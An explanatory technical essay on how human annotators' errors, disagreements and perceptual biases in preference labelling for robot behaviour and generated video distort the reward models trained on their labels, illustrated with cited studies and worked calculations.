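Zhang and colleagues calculated a score by subtracting the percentage of faulty clips that viewers accepted from the percentage of real clips they accepted. If viewers accept 90% of real clips and 60% of faulty ones, the score is 30 points. Someone who makes no mistakes scores 100, and someone who guesses scores about 0. Scores ranged from 25 to 37 points for clips filmed from a third-person view, depending on the generator, and from 48 to 62 for first-person clips.

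Zhang and colleagues describe this as reliable detection, and viewers clearly did better than chance. But for third-person clips, the rates of missed faults and false alarms add up to 63 to 75 points (100 minus the score). Viewers missed some faults because they were instructed to accept a clip unless they saw a clear one. Still, their only task was to look for faults, and annotators who are busy deciding which robot did better may notice even fewer.

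Zhang and colleagues trained 90 people with science or engineering degrees, who found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. They could replay clips in slow motion and mark the moment of each fault. Two people examined each clip, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Objects that vanished or appeared from nowhere were among the most common faults in first-person clips. The researchers chose scenes where physics matters, so the rates may be lower for other videos.

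### Scoring plausibility separately

In several recent evaluations of generated video, raters judge physical plausibility separately from overall preference, and the results show how much a single preference choice can leave out.

Milkey and colleagues' annotators rated how plausible the visible physics was, from 1 to 4, and recorded separately whether the robot finished its task. On a set of 30 prompts, clips from the generator MAGI averaged 3.10 for plausibility, but the robot completed only 6.7% of the tasks. It often stayed nearly still, which breaks no physical law. Clips from another generator, Cosmos 3 Nano, averaged 2.07, and the robot completed 66.7% of the tasks. A reward model trained only on plausibility would therefore favour a robot that does nothing, but using completion alone would reward finishing the task by impossible means.

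A clip can also look plausible and still be wrong. The same 30 prompts described a property that viewers couldn't see in the opening image, such as tea as thick as molasses. Of the 47 clips that looked plausible, 34 failed to show the stated property. In one, the thick tea poured like water, yet the clip got the top plausibility rating. Conversely, 15 of the 28 clips that did show the property looked implausible. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed put, but the robot's hand went through it. Annotators comparing robots can miss similar errors, because a video of a robot easily lifting a crate may look fine whether the crate is supposed to be empty or full.

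*PhysLoop* (2026) uses both kinds of question. Raters first score one video at a time for physical plausibility, visual realism and causal consistency, and are told not to raise the plausibility score because a video looks attractive. They then compare pairs of videos and give an overall preference based on these qualities and whether the video fulfils the task. They can also call a pair a tie or unjudgeable, and these answers are treated as they were in Christiano and colleagues' study.

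Other designs give raters more help deciding what counts as a fault. *PhyGround* (2026) trains them with examples of different levels of realism, then asks for a separate score on each of two to four physical laws. In *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people ranked 801 generated videos after watching reference videos that showed how the objects should move. They could not give ties, so they had to rank one video above another even when both were equally broken.

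#### How far raters agree

People disagree about physical faults even when the topic is narrow. *PhyProbe* (2026) reports that any two of its four annotators gave the same answer on 77.5% of comparisons on average. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.42. All four agreed on 51 of 85 pairs.

For *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), six students rated 50 videos on objects, actions, physics and overall quality, with three ratings for each video. Their ratings were highly consistent overall, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect). But they agreed least about physics, and their ratings became noisier when a video broke physical laws. People may have no common scale for impossible events, so they could agree that a cup has vanished and that a foot has slid but disagree about which is worse.

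More specific questions may therefore help. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026) used yes-or-no questions and told annotators to judge whether a sound matched the physical principle, not whether it was pleasant. Each of the 19,232 items received three answers, and kappa was 0.67. That is higher than in *PhyProbe*, but the videos and tasks also differed, so the wording may not be the reason.

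Milkey and colleagues have cleaner evidence on the effect of wording, though it comes from software judges. When they asked one vision-language model whether clips were plausible, its rankings scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked about specific errors, such as objects vanishing or passing through each other, the score rose to 0.75. Human annotators might also do better with questions about specific errors.

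### Three ways to read a faulty clip

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock on the far side of a room. In clip A it goes straight through a table and arrives in four seconds. In clip B it walks round the table and arrives in seven. The annotator has to answer "Which robot does the task better?" and can reasonably read clip A in three ways.

| What the annotator judges | Reasoning | Choice |
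|---|---|---|
| The behaviour shown | This robot can pass through tables, so it took the quickest route and did no harm | A |
| The rendering | Clip A contains an obvious fault and clip B does not | B |
| The real behaviour that the clip may stand for | A real robot would have crashed into the table | B |
| The same, with a different guess | The table is drawn in the wrong place, and the real robot walked past it | A |

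Annotators who judge the real behaviour have to guess what it was from the clip, so they can disagree even when they read the question the same way. A robot that hits a table, a robot that walks past it and a robot in a simulator where tables aren't solid could all look the same.

Annotators can also choose B for different reasons, either because they object to the rendering or because they expect a crash. The original labels would not show which reason applied, but an engineer could find out by showing the annotators a clip in which the robot walks safely round a flickering table. Only those who object to the rendering should mark it down.

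Pooling the readings makes the problem worse, because the reward model learns a preference that no annotator holds. Suppose 40 in 100 annotators take the clip at face value and rate A two points above B, while the other 60 expect a crash and rate B two points above A. About 42 of the 100 will choose A, so the reward model will learn that B is better by 0.3 points. It will treat walking through a table as a slightly worse way to cross a room.

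Annotators also have to guess when the fault is less dramatic. If a cup vanishes from a robot's hand, the annotator has to decide whether the robot dropped it, put it down out of sight, or is still holding it. An annotator who can't decide has no view of the behaviour, but a forced choice will still record one.

### When a low score is right

The engineer wants a motion to get a low score if the agent could produce it during training. Suppose the simulator fails to detect collisions with thin tabletops. The robot in clip A then does pass through the table in simulation, and rewarding this would teach it to seek out other tables to pass through. The motion will fail on a real robot, so annotators should mark it down. The engineer can also repair the simulator, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues do by asking people which clip is more realistic.

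The same applies when an agent plans with a learned world model, as the apple-eating agent in Rahtz and colleagues' study did. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot will pass through the table, the agent may choose that plan and hit the table. A low score for the predicted motion should steer the agent towards the route round the table.

Low scores for physically impossible behaviour are also right when the video itself is the product. A film-maker who asks for a robot crossing a room doesn't want it to go through the furniture, whatever a real robot would have done. *PhysInOne* has raters rank severe violations lowest unless the prompt justifies them, so a requested video of a ghost passing through a wall need not be ranked lowest.

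The low score is an artefact when only the display is wrong. Suppose the simulated robot passed the table with 20 centimetres to spare, but the video showed the table in the wrong place. The direct route deserves one point more than the detour, so 73% of annotators should choose it. If the drawing error lowers its score by two points, only 27% will.

What the reward model learns from such labels depends on its input. If it receives the video, it may learn to penalise the visible overlap between robot and table, which will do little harm once the drawing is correct. If it receives only the positions of the robot and the table, there is no overlap to detect, so it has to attribute the low score to something else about clip A, such as speed, a straight path or passing close to furniture. The agent may then learn to take long, unnecessary detours around tables.

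## Why answers to the same comparison vary

Suppose 100 annotators compare a walk with a halfway gait and 50 choose each. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the best fit to this split gives the two gaits equal scores. That is right if the annotators saw both gaits clearly and had no preference. But the same split can appear if nobody can see the difference, if half of the annotators firmly prefer the walk and half firmly prefer the halfway gait, or if each annotator's preference changes from one occasion to the next.

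One answer per person can't separate these causes. Putting the same query to the same people again would help.

| Cause of the even split | Can the annotator tell the clips apart? | The annotator's answer on another occasion |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is invisible | No | Varies at random |
| The annotator doesn't care | Yes | Varies at random, or follows a habit such as clicking on the left |
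| Annotators disagree | Yes | Stays the same |
| The annotator's opinion changes | Yes | Varies, perhaps with what they saw just before |

A gap of zero between two behaviours is a good description when people have no preference. It can be badly wrong when the behaviours differ in a way people can't see, for example if two gaits look identical but one wears out the robot's knees. When annotators disagree, a gap of zero doesn't match any of their preferences.

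### Clips that are close in quality

Three studies of simulated robots tested how people's answers change as two clips get closer in quality. In the earliest, *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and chose the one in which the robot did the task better, such as running as fast as possible. A built-in formula scores behaviour on each task, and the researchers measured how similar two clips were by the difference in their total scores. The labellers answered 60 queries at each level of difference, and their choices matched the formula less often as the difference shrank.

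*CLARIFY*, a follow-up by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), let labellers skip unclear pairs. The labellers compared clips of a robot arm turning a dial, an arm hammering a nail and a two-legged robot walking. The clips in a pair differed by 10, 100 or 300 points in the arm tasks and by 1, 10 or 30 in walking. When the difference was larger, people skipped fewer pairs and their choices matched the formula more often. The levels aren't comparable between tasks, since ten points was the smallest difference for the arm tasks and the middle one for walking.

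In both studies the researchers did the labelling themselves, and neither paper reports how many took part. They knew the tasks well and had reason to expect this result. Ordinary annotators might find close pairs even harder.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, tested five participants on 105 pairs of clips of a simulated four-legged robot. Participants watched a reference video of the target gait and chose which of two other gaits was closer to it, or clicked "Can't decide". Each gait combined one of five body heights with one of five tilts, and participants were told to consider only those two features.

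The researchers first calculated how far each gait was from the target:

distance from target = (height error + tilt error) / √2

Height error is a fraction of a 40-centimetre range, and tilt error a fraction of a 20-degree range. For example, a level robot with its body at 29 centimetres is 16 centimetres below the target height of 45. Its height error is 16/40, or 0.4, which makes its distance from the target 0.28. The "discriminability" of a pair is the difference between the two gaits' distances, so pairing this gait with one that matches the target exactly gives a discriminability of 0.28.

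Participants clicked "Can't decide" about 60% of the time when discriminability was lowest, and never when it was above 0.4. When they did choose a gait, they picked the one closer to the target more than 80% of the time at every discriminability level, and every time at levels above 0.3.

A forced choice would have made the answers to the closest pairs look much less accurate. If people were right 80% of the time in the 40% of cases where they had an answer, and guessed in the other 60%, they would have been right 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% of the time. Nobody could have separated the guesses from the real judgments afterwards.

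These results don't show how often people failed to see a difference. A crouching robot with its body at 29 centimetres and a tall one at 61 are both 16 centimetres from the target height. If both are level, their discriminability is zero, even though people could easily tell them apart. Kadokawa and colleagues point out that people may struggle to choose between two easily distinguished gaits because both are about equally good or bad. Their "Can't decide" button covers both this case and pairs that look the same. Asking separately whether the two gaits looked different would have distinguished these two cases.

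### When a wrong answer isn't a mistake

All three studies count an answer as wrong when it disagrees with a score or target that the researchers chose. This is reasonable when an annotator misses that one robot is faster. But an annotator can also see both clips clearly and weigh their qualities differently from the researchers' formula.

Suppose one of the four-legged robot's gaits is level but 16 centimetres too high, and another is at the right height but tilted by 4 degrees. Their distances from the target are 0.28 and 0.14, so the tilted gait is the "correct" choice. A participant who thinks tilt matters much more than height would choose the level gait. The instructions allowed this choice, because participants could give either feature priority as long as they considered both.

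The walking task in *CLARIFY* has a similar problem. Labellers were instructed to choose the robot that stood more stably, to compare speed only if both were equally stable, and to compare posture only if speed was equal too. The formula instead produces a single total. If one robot is slightly steadier and the other is much faster, a labeller who follows the instructions must choose the steadier one, even if the faster one has the higher total.

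Differences in taste could produce the main result of these experiments even if annotators saw every clip clearly. An annotator might notice every detail and always give the same answer to the same comparison, but have a liking for smooth movement that can shift the comparison by up to two points relative to the formula. This annotator would always agree with the formula when two clips are ten points apart, but often disagree when they are one point apart. Agreement would fall as the clips get closer, without the annotator making any mistakes.

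The skipped pairs are better evidence that people found close comparisons hard, because a skip doesn't depend on the formula being right. In the drone study, even a person's own hand-written formula predicted their choices poorly.

### How query selection finds hard pairs

Many pairs chosen at random would be easy to judge. Engineers often look instead for pairs on which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, because a label on a pair it already predicts confidently seems to improve it little. One method picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, these are the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward, so if the model is reasonably accurate, people will often find them close too.

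Like ReQueST's uncertainty search, another method picks the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. This should avoid pairs that every copy predicts to be equal. But *S-EPOA* includes an approximate proof that the method still tends to pick pairs of clips with similar value.

Uncertainty about scores has its largest effect on close pairs, because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest in the middle. For example, two copies might differ by one point in their estimates of the gap between a pair of clips. If the true gap is zero, they might estimate −0.5 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, a difference of 0.24. If the true gap is four, they might estimate 3.5 and 4.5, which gives 0.97 and 0.99, a difference of only 0.02.

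The proof assumes that the copies are equally uncertain about every clip, and that their errors on the two clips in a pair are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. The copies' scores for an unfamiliar gait may differ so much that it gets selected even though people would find it obviously bad, and such a query is well worth asking. Errors on two almost identical clips are likely to be similar, because a network that overrates one will probably overrate the other. These errors cancel when the scores are subtracted, so near-duplicates are less likely to be selected than the proof suggests. A walk and a blend of about equal value are still likely to be selected, and the annotator can see the difference between them but may not know which gait is better.

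*CLARIFY* tested two ways of choosing queries on a walking task, collecting 100 responses from labellers in each of three runs. When the researchers selected pairs by disagreement, labellers gave a preference on 53% of them, and 67% of those preferences matched the formula. Every 100 queries therefore produced only about 36 labels that matched the formula, and about 18 that contradicted it.

The alternative method used people's earlier answers to learn which pairs they could judge. It trained a network to place clips far apart when people had chosen between them and close together when people had skipped the pair, then used the distances to predict which new pairs would be clear. People gave a preference on 63% of these pairs, and 87% of their preferences matched, so about 55 of every 100 queries produced a matching label. The robot trained this way also scored higher on the task, 421 against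 266.

Choosing only the clearest pairs isn't a good solution either. When the researchers tried this with simulated labellers, the robot arm's success at turning the dial dropped from 78% to 61%. They suspect that the selected pairs were too similar to one another. This approach can also leave in-between behaviours without labels, so their scores have to be estimated from labels on other behaviours. Engineers can avoid this by having a halfway gait compared with one that is clearly better and one that is clearly worse. These comparisons may be easy even if the halfway gait is hard to rank against a similar one.

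### People who see different digits

An even split can also come from people who are each quite sure of their answer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied this with handwritten digits. They used a generative model to make images on the boundary between two digits, guided by neural networks that classify digits. In one method, a single network had to give, say, "3" and "7" equal probability. In another, one network had to give "3" a high probability while a second network gave "7" a high probability.

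To avoid unrecognisable blurs like Lang and Baum's, the researchers first ran a separate experiment in which they asked people, "Is this image a digit?" After removing people who failed checks with ordinary digits, they had answers from 276 participants on nearly 20,000 images. They trained a network to predict the share of people who would answer yes, and its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the real shares. They then used the network to guide the generator, and kept only images with a predicted share above one half.

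This screen removes most of the unrecognisable images, but an image can pass even if almost half of viewers would say that it isn't a digit. The main experiment asked "What number is this image?" and offered only the ten digits as answers, so those viewers couldn't say that an image wasn't a digit.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people and gave each of them 500 trials. They excluded 154 who got less than 70% of the check images right. The remaining 246 gave about 123,000 answers on 19,952 images, or roughly six per image. More than a third of the recruits failed this easy check, which matters because careless answers can also produce an even split.

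People mostly agreed on about half of the images. For nearly 80% of all images, the two intended digits received at least 80% of the answers, so the images seldom looked like a third digit. How often people were divided depended heavily on the digits. The researchers counted an image as a success if the intended pair received at least 80% of the answers and each digit in the pair received at least 10%. More than 35% of images between 1 and 7, or between 4 and 9, were successes, compared with less than 3% of those between 1 and 8. But each image received only six answers, so one accidental answer could make an image count as a success even if people otherwise agreed on it.

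Wei and colleagues therefore needed another way to show that people really differed. They took networks trained on ordinary digits and trained them further on all participants' answers, which improved accuracy at predicting new answers by about 20%. They then trained a separate copy for each participant on that person's answers, which raised accuracy by about another 5% on average and improved it for 241 of the 246 people. If the differences between people had been pure chance, someone's earlier answers would not have helped predict their later ones.

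Part of the improvement may come from answering habits. Someone who clicks "9" whenever they are unsure is predictable even if they see the image the same way as everyone else. Still, a laboratory follow-up with 18 people suggests that the models learned something specific about each person. The researchers used pairs of individual models to generate images that one participant should call a 3, for example, and another should call a 7. Compared with the original images, these made the two people choose different target digits only about 3% more often. When they did differ, their answers went in the predicted direction about 12% more often.

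The study also tested how well a network's uncertainty matches people's. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the division among viewers was 0.08 before training on human answers and 0.74 afterwards. The first figure is low partly because, for many of the images, individual networks were confident but contradicted each other. Even so, a network trained on clear examples may not predict which in-between examples will divide people.

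A smaller study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to facial expressions. Participants saw each generated face for a fifth of a second and chose one of six emotions. After excluding 34 people who failed the checks, the study had 22,450 answers on 1,678 images from 66 people. Models trained on individuals' answers were about 3% more accurate than the model trained on the whole group's answers.

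These experiments asked people to name images, so they don't measure disagreement about preferences, but differences in naming could easily cause such disagreement. If some annotators see a halfway gait as a gentle run and others see it as a limp, they may rank it differently even though they all agree that gentle runs are good and limps are bad. Annotators who see the same gait can also disagree because they want different things, such as speed or steadiness.

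Repeating queries would show how much of a split comes from stable disagreement. If an annotator picks their favourite with probability p each time, the chance that they give the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for someone who guesses and 100% for someone with a fixed opinion. If annotators are evenly divided between the two options but repeat their own answers 80% of the time, each one chooses their favourite about 89% of the time, and most of the variation comes from differences between people.

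### What the annotator has just seen

People's answers also depend on what they saw earlier. After watching one movement for a while, they see less of it in an ambiguous one. To measure this, de la Rosa, Ekramnia and Bülthoff (2016), in *Action Recognition and Movement Direction Discrimination Tasks*, blended a handshake with a high-five, both shown as dot figures. Fifteen people watched one of the original movements 30 times, then three more times before each test. In each test, they saw a still frame of a blend (35 to 55% high-five) for a tenth of a second and said whether it looked more like a handshake or a high-five.

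People were more likely to call the blend a handshake after watching high-fives, and a high-five after watching handshakes. Playing the original movement backwards made no clear difference. The effect did not appear in an earlier experiment that used words naming the actions instead of films, which suggests that it comes from watching the movement rather than just thinking about its name.

If the result carries over to gaits, training itself could change how annotators see a blend. As an agent learns to run, it produces more runs, so annotators will spend the later sessions watching them. A halfway gait should then look more like a walk than it did at the start. Annotators looking for a good run may choose it less often, even though the clip hasn't changed. Collecting more labels in the same session would not correct this, because every annotator has been watching the same kind of clip.

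Brief exposure can have the opposite effect. In *Love at second sight* (Taubert and colleagues, 2016), 16 students each saw 30 faces in random order and judged ten times whether each face was attractive. They were more likely to call a face attractive when they generally found the previous face attractive (p < 0.001). The face two places earlier also had an effect. As a check, the researchers tested the face that came next and found that it was not related to the judgment.

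Answers may vary because people tend to repeat their last answer. In *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* (2017), people rated attractiveness on a sliding bar without numbers, so they weren't simply pressing the same key twice. Their ratings of unfamiliar faces were still biased towards the previous face. The paper notes that no such experiment can completely exclude a bias in responding, but whether or not the bias is in responding, it affects the label an engineer receives.

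What people have just seen can affect their perception in two opposite ways. *Working Memory Maintenance Modulates Serial Dependence Effects of Perceived Emotional Expression* (2019) describes both: people who look at a sad face for several seconds see the next face as less sad, but recently viewed items can also make the next one look more like them. According to *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* (2026), research on simpler images suggests that the direction depends on how long each item is visible, how similar the items are and how close together they appear. Annotators watch clips of only one or two seconds but may watch hundreds of similar ones in a row, so they could experience both effects, and it is hard to predict which will be stronger in preference labelling.

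Comparing two clips offers some protection, because the gap between them stays the same if a good clip in the previous query raises an annotator's opinion of both equally. But the effect may be uneven. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016), found that an attractive face raised the rating of the next face only when both were of the same sex. A good run might similarly raise the rating of another run but not that of a walk. If it adds 0.4 points to a run that is actually as good as the walk, 60% of annotators will choose the run, and if a bad run subtracts 0.4 points, 40% will.

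When queries come in random order, these shifts vary between annotators and largely average out, so they count as noise. They become an artefact if the same kind of clip always comes first, for instance if the interface plays an excellent run before every query as a reminder of the goal.

### Choices and ratings

Speech researchers have a method for telling graded opinions from inconsistent ones. When listeners choose between words such as "beach" and "peach", some people's identification curves rise steeply at the boundary and others' rise slowly. Researchers used to take a slow rise to mean poor or noisy perception, but Kim, McMurray and colleagues (2025) explain in *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* that it can have quite different causes.

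One listener may hear a sound as 30% "peach" and choose "peach" on 30% of trials. Another may hear every sound as clearly one word or the other, but mishear this one as "peach" on 30% of trials. Their forced choices look identical. Repeating the question many times doesn't distinguish the two listeners, because it measures only p, the share of "peach" answers. The variance of a two-way choice is always p(1 − p), so it adds no information.

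The alternative is to have listeners mark a point on a line between the two words, and to play each sound several times. Applied to gaits, with 0 for a walk and 100 for a run, two viewers might rate the same halfway blend like this:

| Viewer | Six ratings of the same blend | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a mixture each time | 47, 52, 50, 55, 46, 50 | 50 |
| Sees a walk or a run each time | 4, 95, 98, 6, 3, 94 | 50 |

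The two viewers' answers have the same average, but their spread shows that the first viewer consistently sees something in between, while the second keeps switching between two clear impressions.

Kim and colleagues used this method with 68 listeners, who each rated nine sounds six times for each of eight pairs of words. Listeners who gave scattered ratings for one pair usually did so for the others too, with an average correlation of 0.67. The steepness of a listener's curve was much less stable from pair to pair, with a correlation of 0.36. Questionnaire scores for worry, impulsiveness and autistic traits predicted neither scatter nor steepness. If annotators of gaits are similar, some will be inconsistent across many kinds of comparison, and repeating queries will be the only way to identify them.

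Estimating steepness and scatter separately can also reverse the conclusion drawn from a simple average. Kutlu, Kim and McMurray (2025), in *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years*, followed 225 children for four years and had them rate sounds from five pairs of words each year. The average curve became steeper in higher grades, which suggested that the children were learning to hear sharper categories. But the separate estimates showed that individual children's ratings had become slightly more graded and considerably more consistent.

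When a viewer's boundary between two categories shifts from trial to trial, averaging the trials flattens the curve. If the boundary between walking and running is at 40% on one trial and 60% on another, the viewer calls a 50% blend "run" on the first and "walk" on the second, and the average slopes gently although neither trial did. As the children's answers became more consistent, this effect shrank and the average curve steepened. The evidence for more graded ratings is weaker than the evidence for greater consistency, though, because children who joined the study in a later grade had steeper curves than those who joined earlier.

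The same reasoning should apply to preferences, although nobody in these studies rated which of two things was better. Suppose annotators see the same pair several times, and each time mark a point on a line from "the walk is much better" to "the blend is much better". An annotator with no preference should mark near the middle each time. One whose opinion keeps changing should mark towards both ends. If annotators disagree with one another, each person's marks should be close together, but in a different place from other people's.

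Ratings need to be read with some caution because people use scales differently. Several of Kim and colleagues' listeners marked mostly the ends of the line, and an annotator with the same habit could give an extreme rating when their preference is weak. Marks near the middle are also ambiguous, because the annotator could think the two gaits are equally good or could see no difference between them. Asking whether the two clips show the same movement would distinguish these cases.

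## What noise and systematic bias do to a reward model

Training turns these varied answers into a single score for each behaviour. If annotators make mistakes at random, the scores move closer together but usually stay in the right order. But a shared dislike of how blends look can put the scores in the wrong order, and collecting more labels won't correct it.

### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers A to B with probability p, but slips and gives the opposite answer with probability e. A gets the vote if the annotator prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does. The share of votes for A is therefore

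(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If a run is worth one point more than a walk, p is 0.731. If annotators mistakenly pick the other option 20% of the time, the run's share falls to 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.2, or 0.639. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that share corresponds to a gap of ln(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57 points instead of one.

The run still scores higher than the walk at any flip rate below one half, because a share above 50% then stays above 50%. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above one half the order reverses.

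More labels make it easier to see which gait is ahead. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the run's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. A flip rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels as no flips, and a rate of 40% requires about 25 times as many.

Collecting more labels does not recover the missing 0.43 points, however. To do that, an engineer has to know e and solve the equation for p. Christiano and colleagues did this when they assumed that one response in ten is random. Half of random responses match the annotator's preference by chance, so their assumption is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

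Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With 20% flips, no behaviour can get more than 80% of the votes, so a three-point gap shrinks to 1.22. This makes the gaps inconsistent with each other. If three gaits are spaced one point apart, flips reduce each one-point gap to 0.57, for a total of 1.14, but comparing the best gait directly with the worst gives a gap of 0.99. The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the engineer asked about.

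For some purposes, it is enough to know which behaviour is better, without knowing by how much. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, describe an algorithm that makes a small random change to an agent, collects comparisons between the old and new behaviour, and adjusts the agent in the direction of the change if most votes favour the new behaviour. They prove that this works without the Bradley-Terry rule, as long as the chance of choosing a behaviour rises with its advantage in reward and is 50% when there is no advantage. Both conditions hold when every vote has the same chance of being flipped and that chance is below one half.

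### Flips near a category boundary

Annotators may make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose each extra 20% of run adds one point of value, and people compare only neighbouring gaits. They make mistakes on 5% of comparisons at either end of the continuum, 20% of those nearer the middle, and 40% of those between the 40% and 60% blends, which lie on either side of the category boundary. The average flip rate is 18%, close to the uniform rate above.

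| Run in the blend | True value | Learned reward, 20% flips everywhere | Learned reward, flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Both learned rewards rank the gaits correctly. Uniform flips keep the steps equal, so only the curve's scale changes. When flips cluster near the boundary, the step across it shrinks to about a fifth of the size of the steps at either end, leaving the curve nearly flat in the middle.

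If we add an energy penalty of 0.5 points for every extra 20% of run, each step under uniform flips still gains slightly more than it loses, so an agent that improves by small changes will go all the way to a run. Under clustered flips, the step from 40% to 60% gains 0.19 points and loses 0.5, so the agent will stop at 40%, although a full run would score higher. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites related research showing that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be hard to train an agent on, because its scores are too flat.

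This flattening is the opposite of the steep step that categorical perception predicts. Either could happen with gaits, depending on whether the boundary makes people surer of the difference or less sure what they are looking at. The two effects could also cancel out.

### A shared dislike of the blend

Suppose instead that annotators make no random errors, but all of them dislike how the blend looks, as people sometimes dislike blended faces. The walk is worth 0, the blend 0.5 and the run 1. The dislike lowers the blend's score by 0.8, to −0.3, which is below the walk's.

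| Choice | Without the dislike | With the dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Blend over walk | 62% | 43% |
| Run over blend | 62% | 79% |
| Run over walk | 73% | 73% |

With 100 labels comparing the blend and the walk, the 95% confidence interval for the blend's advantage is about −0.7 to 0.1 points. With 10,000 labels, it is −0.34 to −0.26. The correct value, 0.5, is outside both intervals, so the extra labels only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

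The biased labels also fit the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly. The step from walk to blend is −0.3 and the step from blend to run is 1.3, which add up to the one-point gap people report when they compare the walk and run directly. An engineer who checks whether the gaps add up could therefore detect uniform flips, which do little harm to the order, but miss the dislike of the blend, which changes the order.

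An agent free to choose any gait will run, as it would have with the correct scores. The dislike matters when the blend is the best option. Suppose energy penalties are 0 for the walk, 0.1 for the blend and 0.8 for the run. The true totals are then 0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the robot should use the blend. Under the learned reward the blend's total is −0.4, so the robot runs and drains its battery. If it works in a building where running isn't allowed, it will walk, although the blend would have been 0.4 points better. An agent that improves by small changes could also get stuck at the walk, because the blend scores lower.

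Further training is unlikely to correct a reward model that underrates a behaviour, because the agent stops producing that behaviour and annotators rarely get another chance to judge it. Overrating is easier to correct, since the agent produces the overrated behaviour often and annotators can mark it down.

### Agreement between annotators

Engineers often check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. If a share q of annotators choose the blend, two annotators picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², the same formula as for one annotator answering twice.

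Flips at a uniform rate of 20% reduce the blend's share against the walk from 62% to 57%, so the majority still correctly chooses the blend. The 0.8-point dislike instead reduces the share from 62% to 43%, so the majority wrongly chooses the walk. Agreement between raters is 51% in both cases.

A stronger shared dislike of the blend would make the labels look more reliable. If it lowered annotators' ratings of the blend by three points, 92% of them would choose the walk and agreement would rise to 86%. Unbiased annotators who made no mistakes would agree only 53% of the time, because the two gaits are close in value. An engineer who kept only the queries with high agreement would therefore discard unbiased labels in favour of biased ones.

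*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared errors outside the laboratory. When annotators work under the same conditions and see the same material, their judgments may shift in the same direction, and a reward model will probably learn the shift. Even a rise from 50% to 53% in how often people choose an answer adds 0.12 points to that answer's score.

Asking annotators for their reasons may not expose the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. Similarly, an annotator who dislikes a blend because of how it looks could sincerely say they dislike it because it seems unstable.

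### Experiments with noisy labels

#### Uniform flips

Wu also trained reward models on people's choices between AI answers, after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The average score gap between better and worse answers halved with 16% of the labels wrong in a small model and 33% wrong in a larger one. Accuracy at picking the better answer changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points in the small model.

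This broadly matches the flip formula, in which gaps shrink long before the order changes. Under the formula, a three-point gap halves when 15% of labels are flipped, and very small gaps halve at nearly 25%, so it doesn't explain the 33% at which the larger model's gaps halved. But the formula assumes that the model exactly reproduces the share of votes on each pair, and a network trained on one label per pair doesn't have to.

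When half of the labels were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. But its scores still tended to be higher for longer answers. A reward model trained on pure guesses about blends might likewise base its scores on something superficial, such as speed, instead of scoring all the blends equally.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly slow decline. With a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, the reward model scored 0.80 on a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.76 with half of them random, 0.72 with three-quarters random and 0.53 with all of them random. Half of the random labels will be correct by chance, so these conditions correspond to flip rates of 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50%.

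In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance followed the same trend as without noise, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that training needs more comparisons for the noise to average out. These errors came from the Bradley-Terry rule, so they were most common on close pairs. They shouldn't have shrunk the gaps between learned rewards, as errors beyond those the rule predicts do.

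Results with simulated robots are more uneven. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) flipped labels in sets of 100 to 500 pairs, including some that people had labelled. One of the reward models they tested came from *Preference Transformer* (2023). On recordings of a two-legged walker that included expert walking, the correlation between this model's scores and the simulator's own reward fell from 0.50 with no added flips to 0.11 with 20% flips, but the trained agent scored about 109 in both cases. On similar recordings of a one-legged hopper, the agent's score dropped from 90 to 68.

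An agent can do well even when its reward model is poor, perhaps because it learns from recordings that already contain good behaviour. If so, a poor reward model is more of a concern when the useful behaviour is a blend that appears in few recordings.

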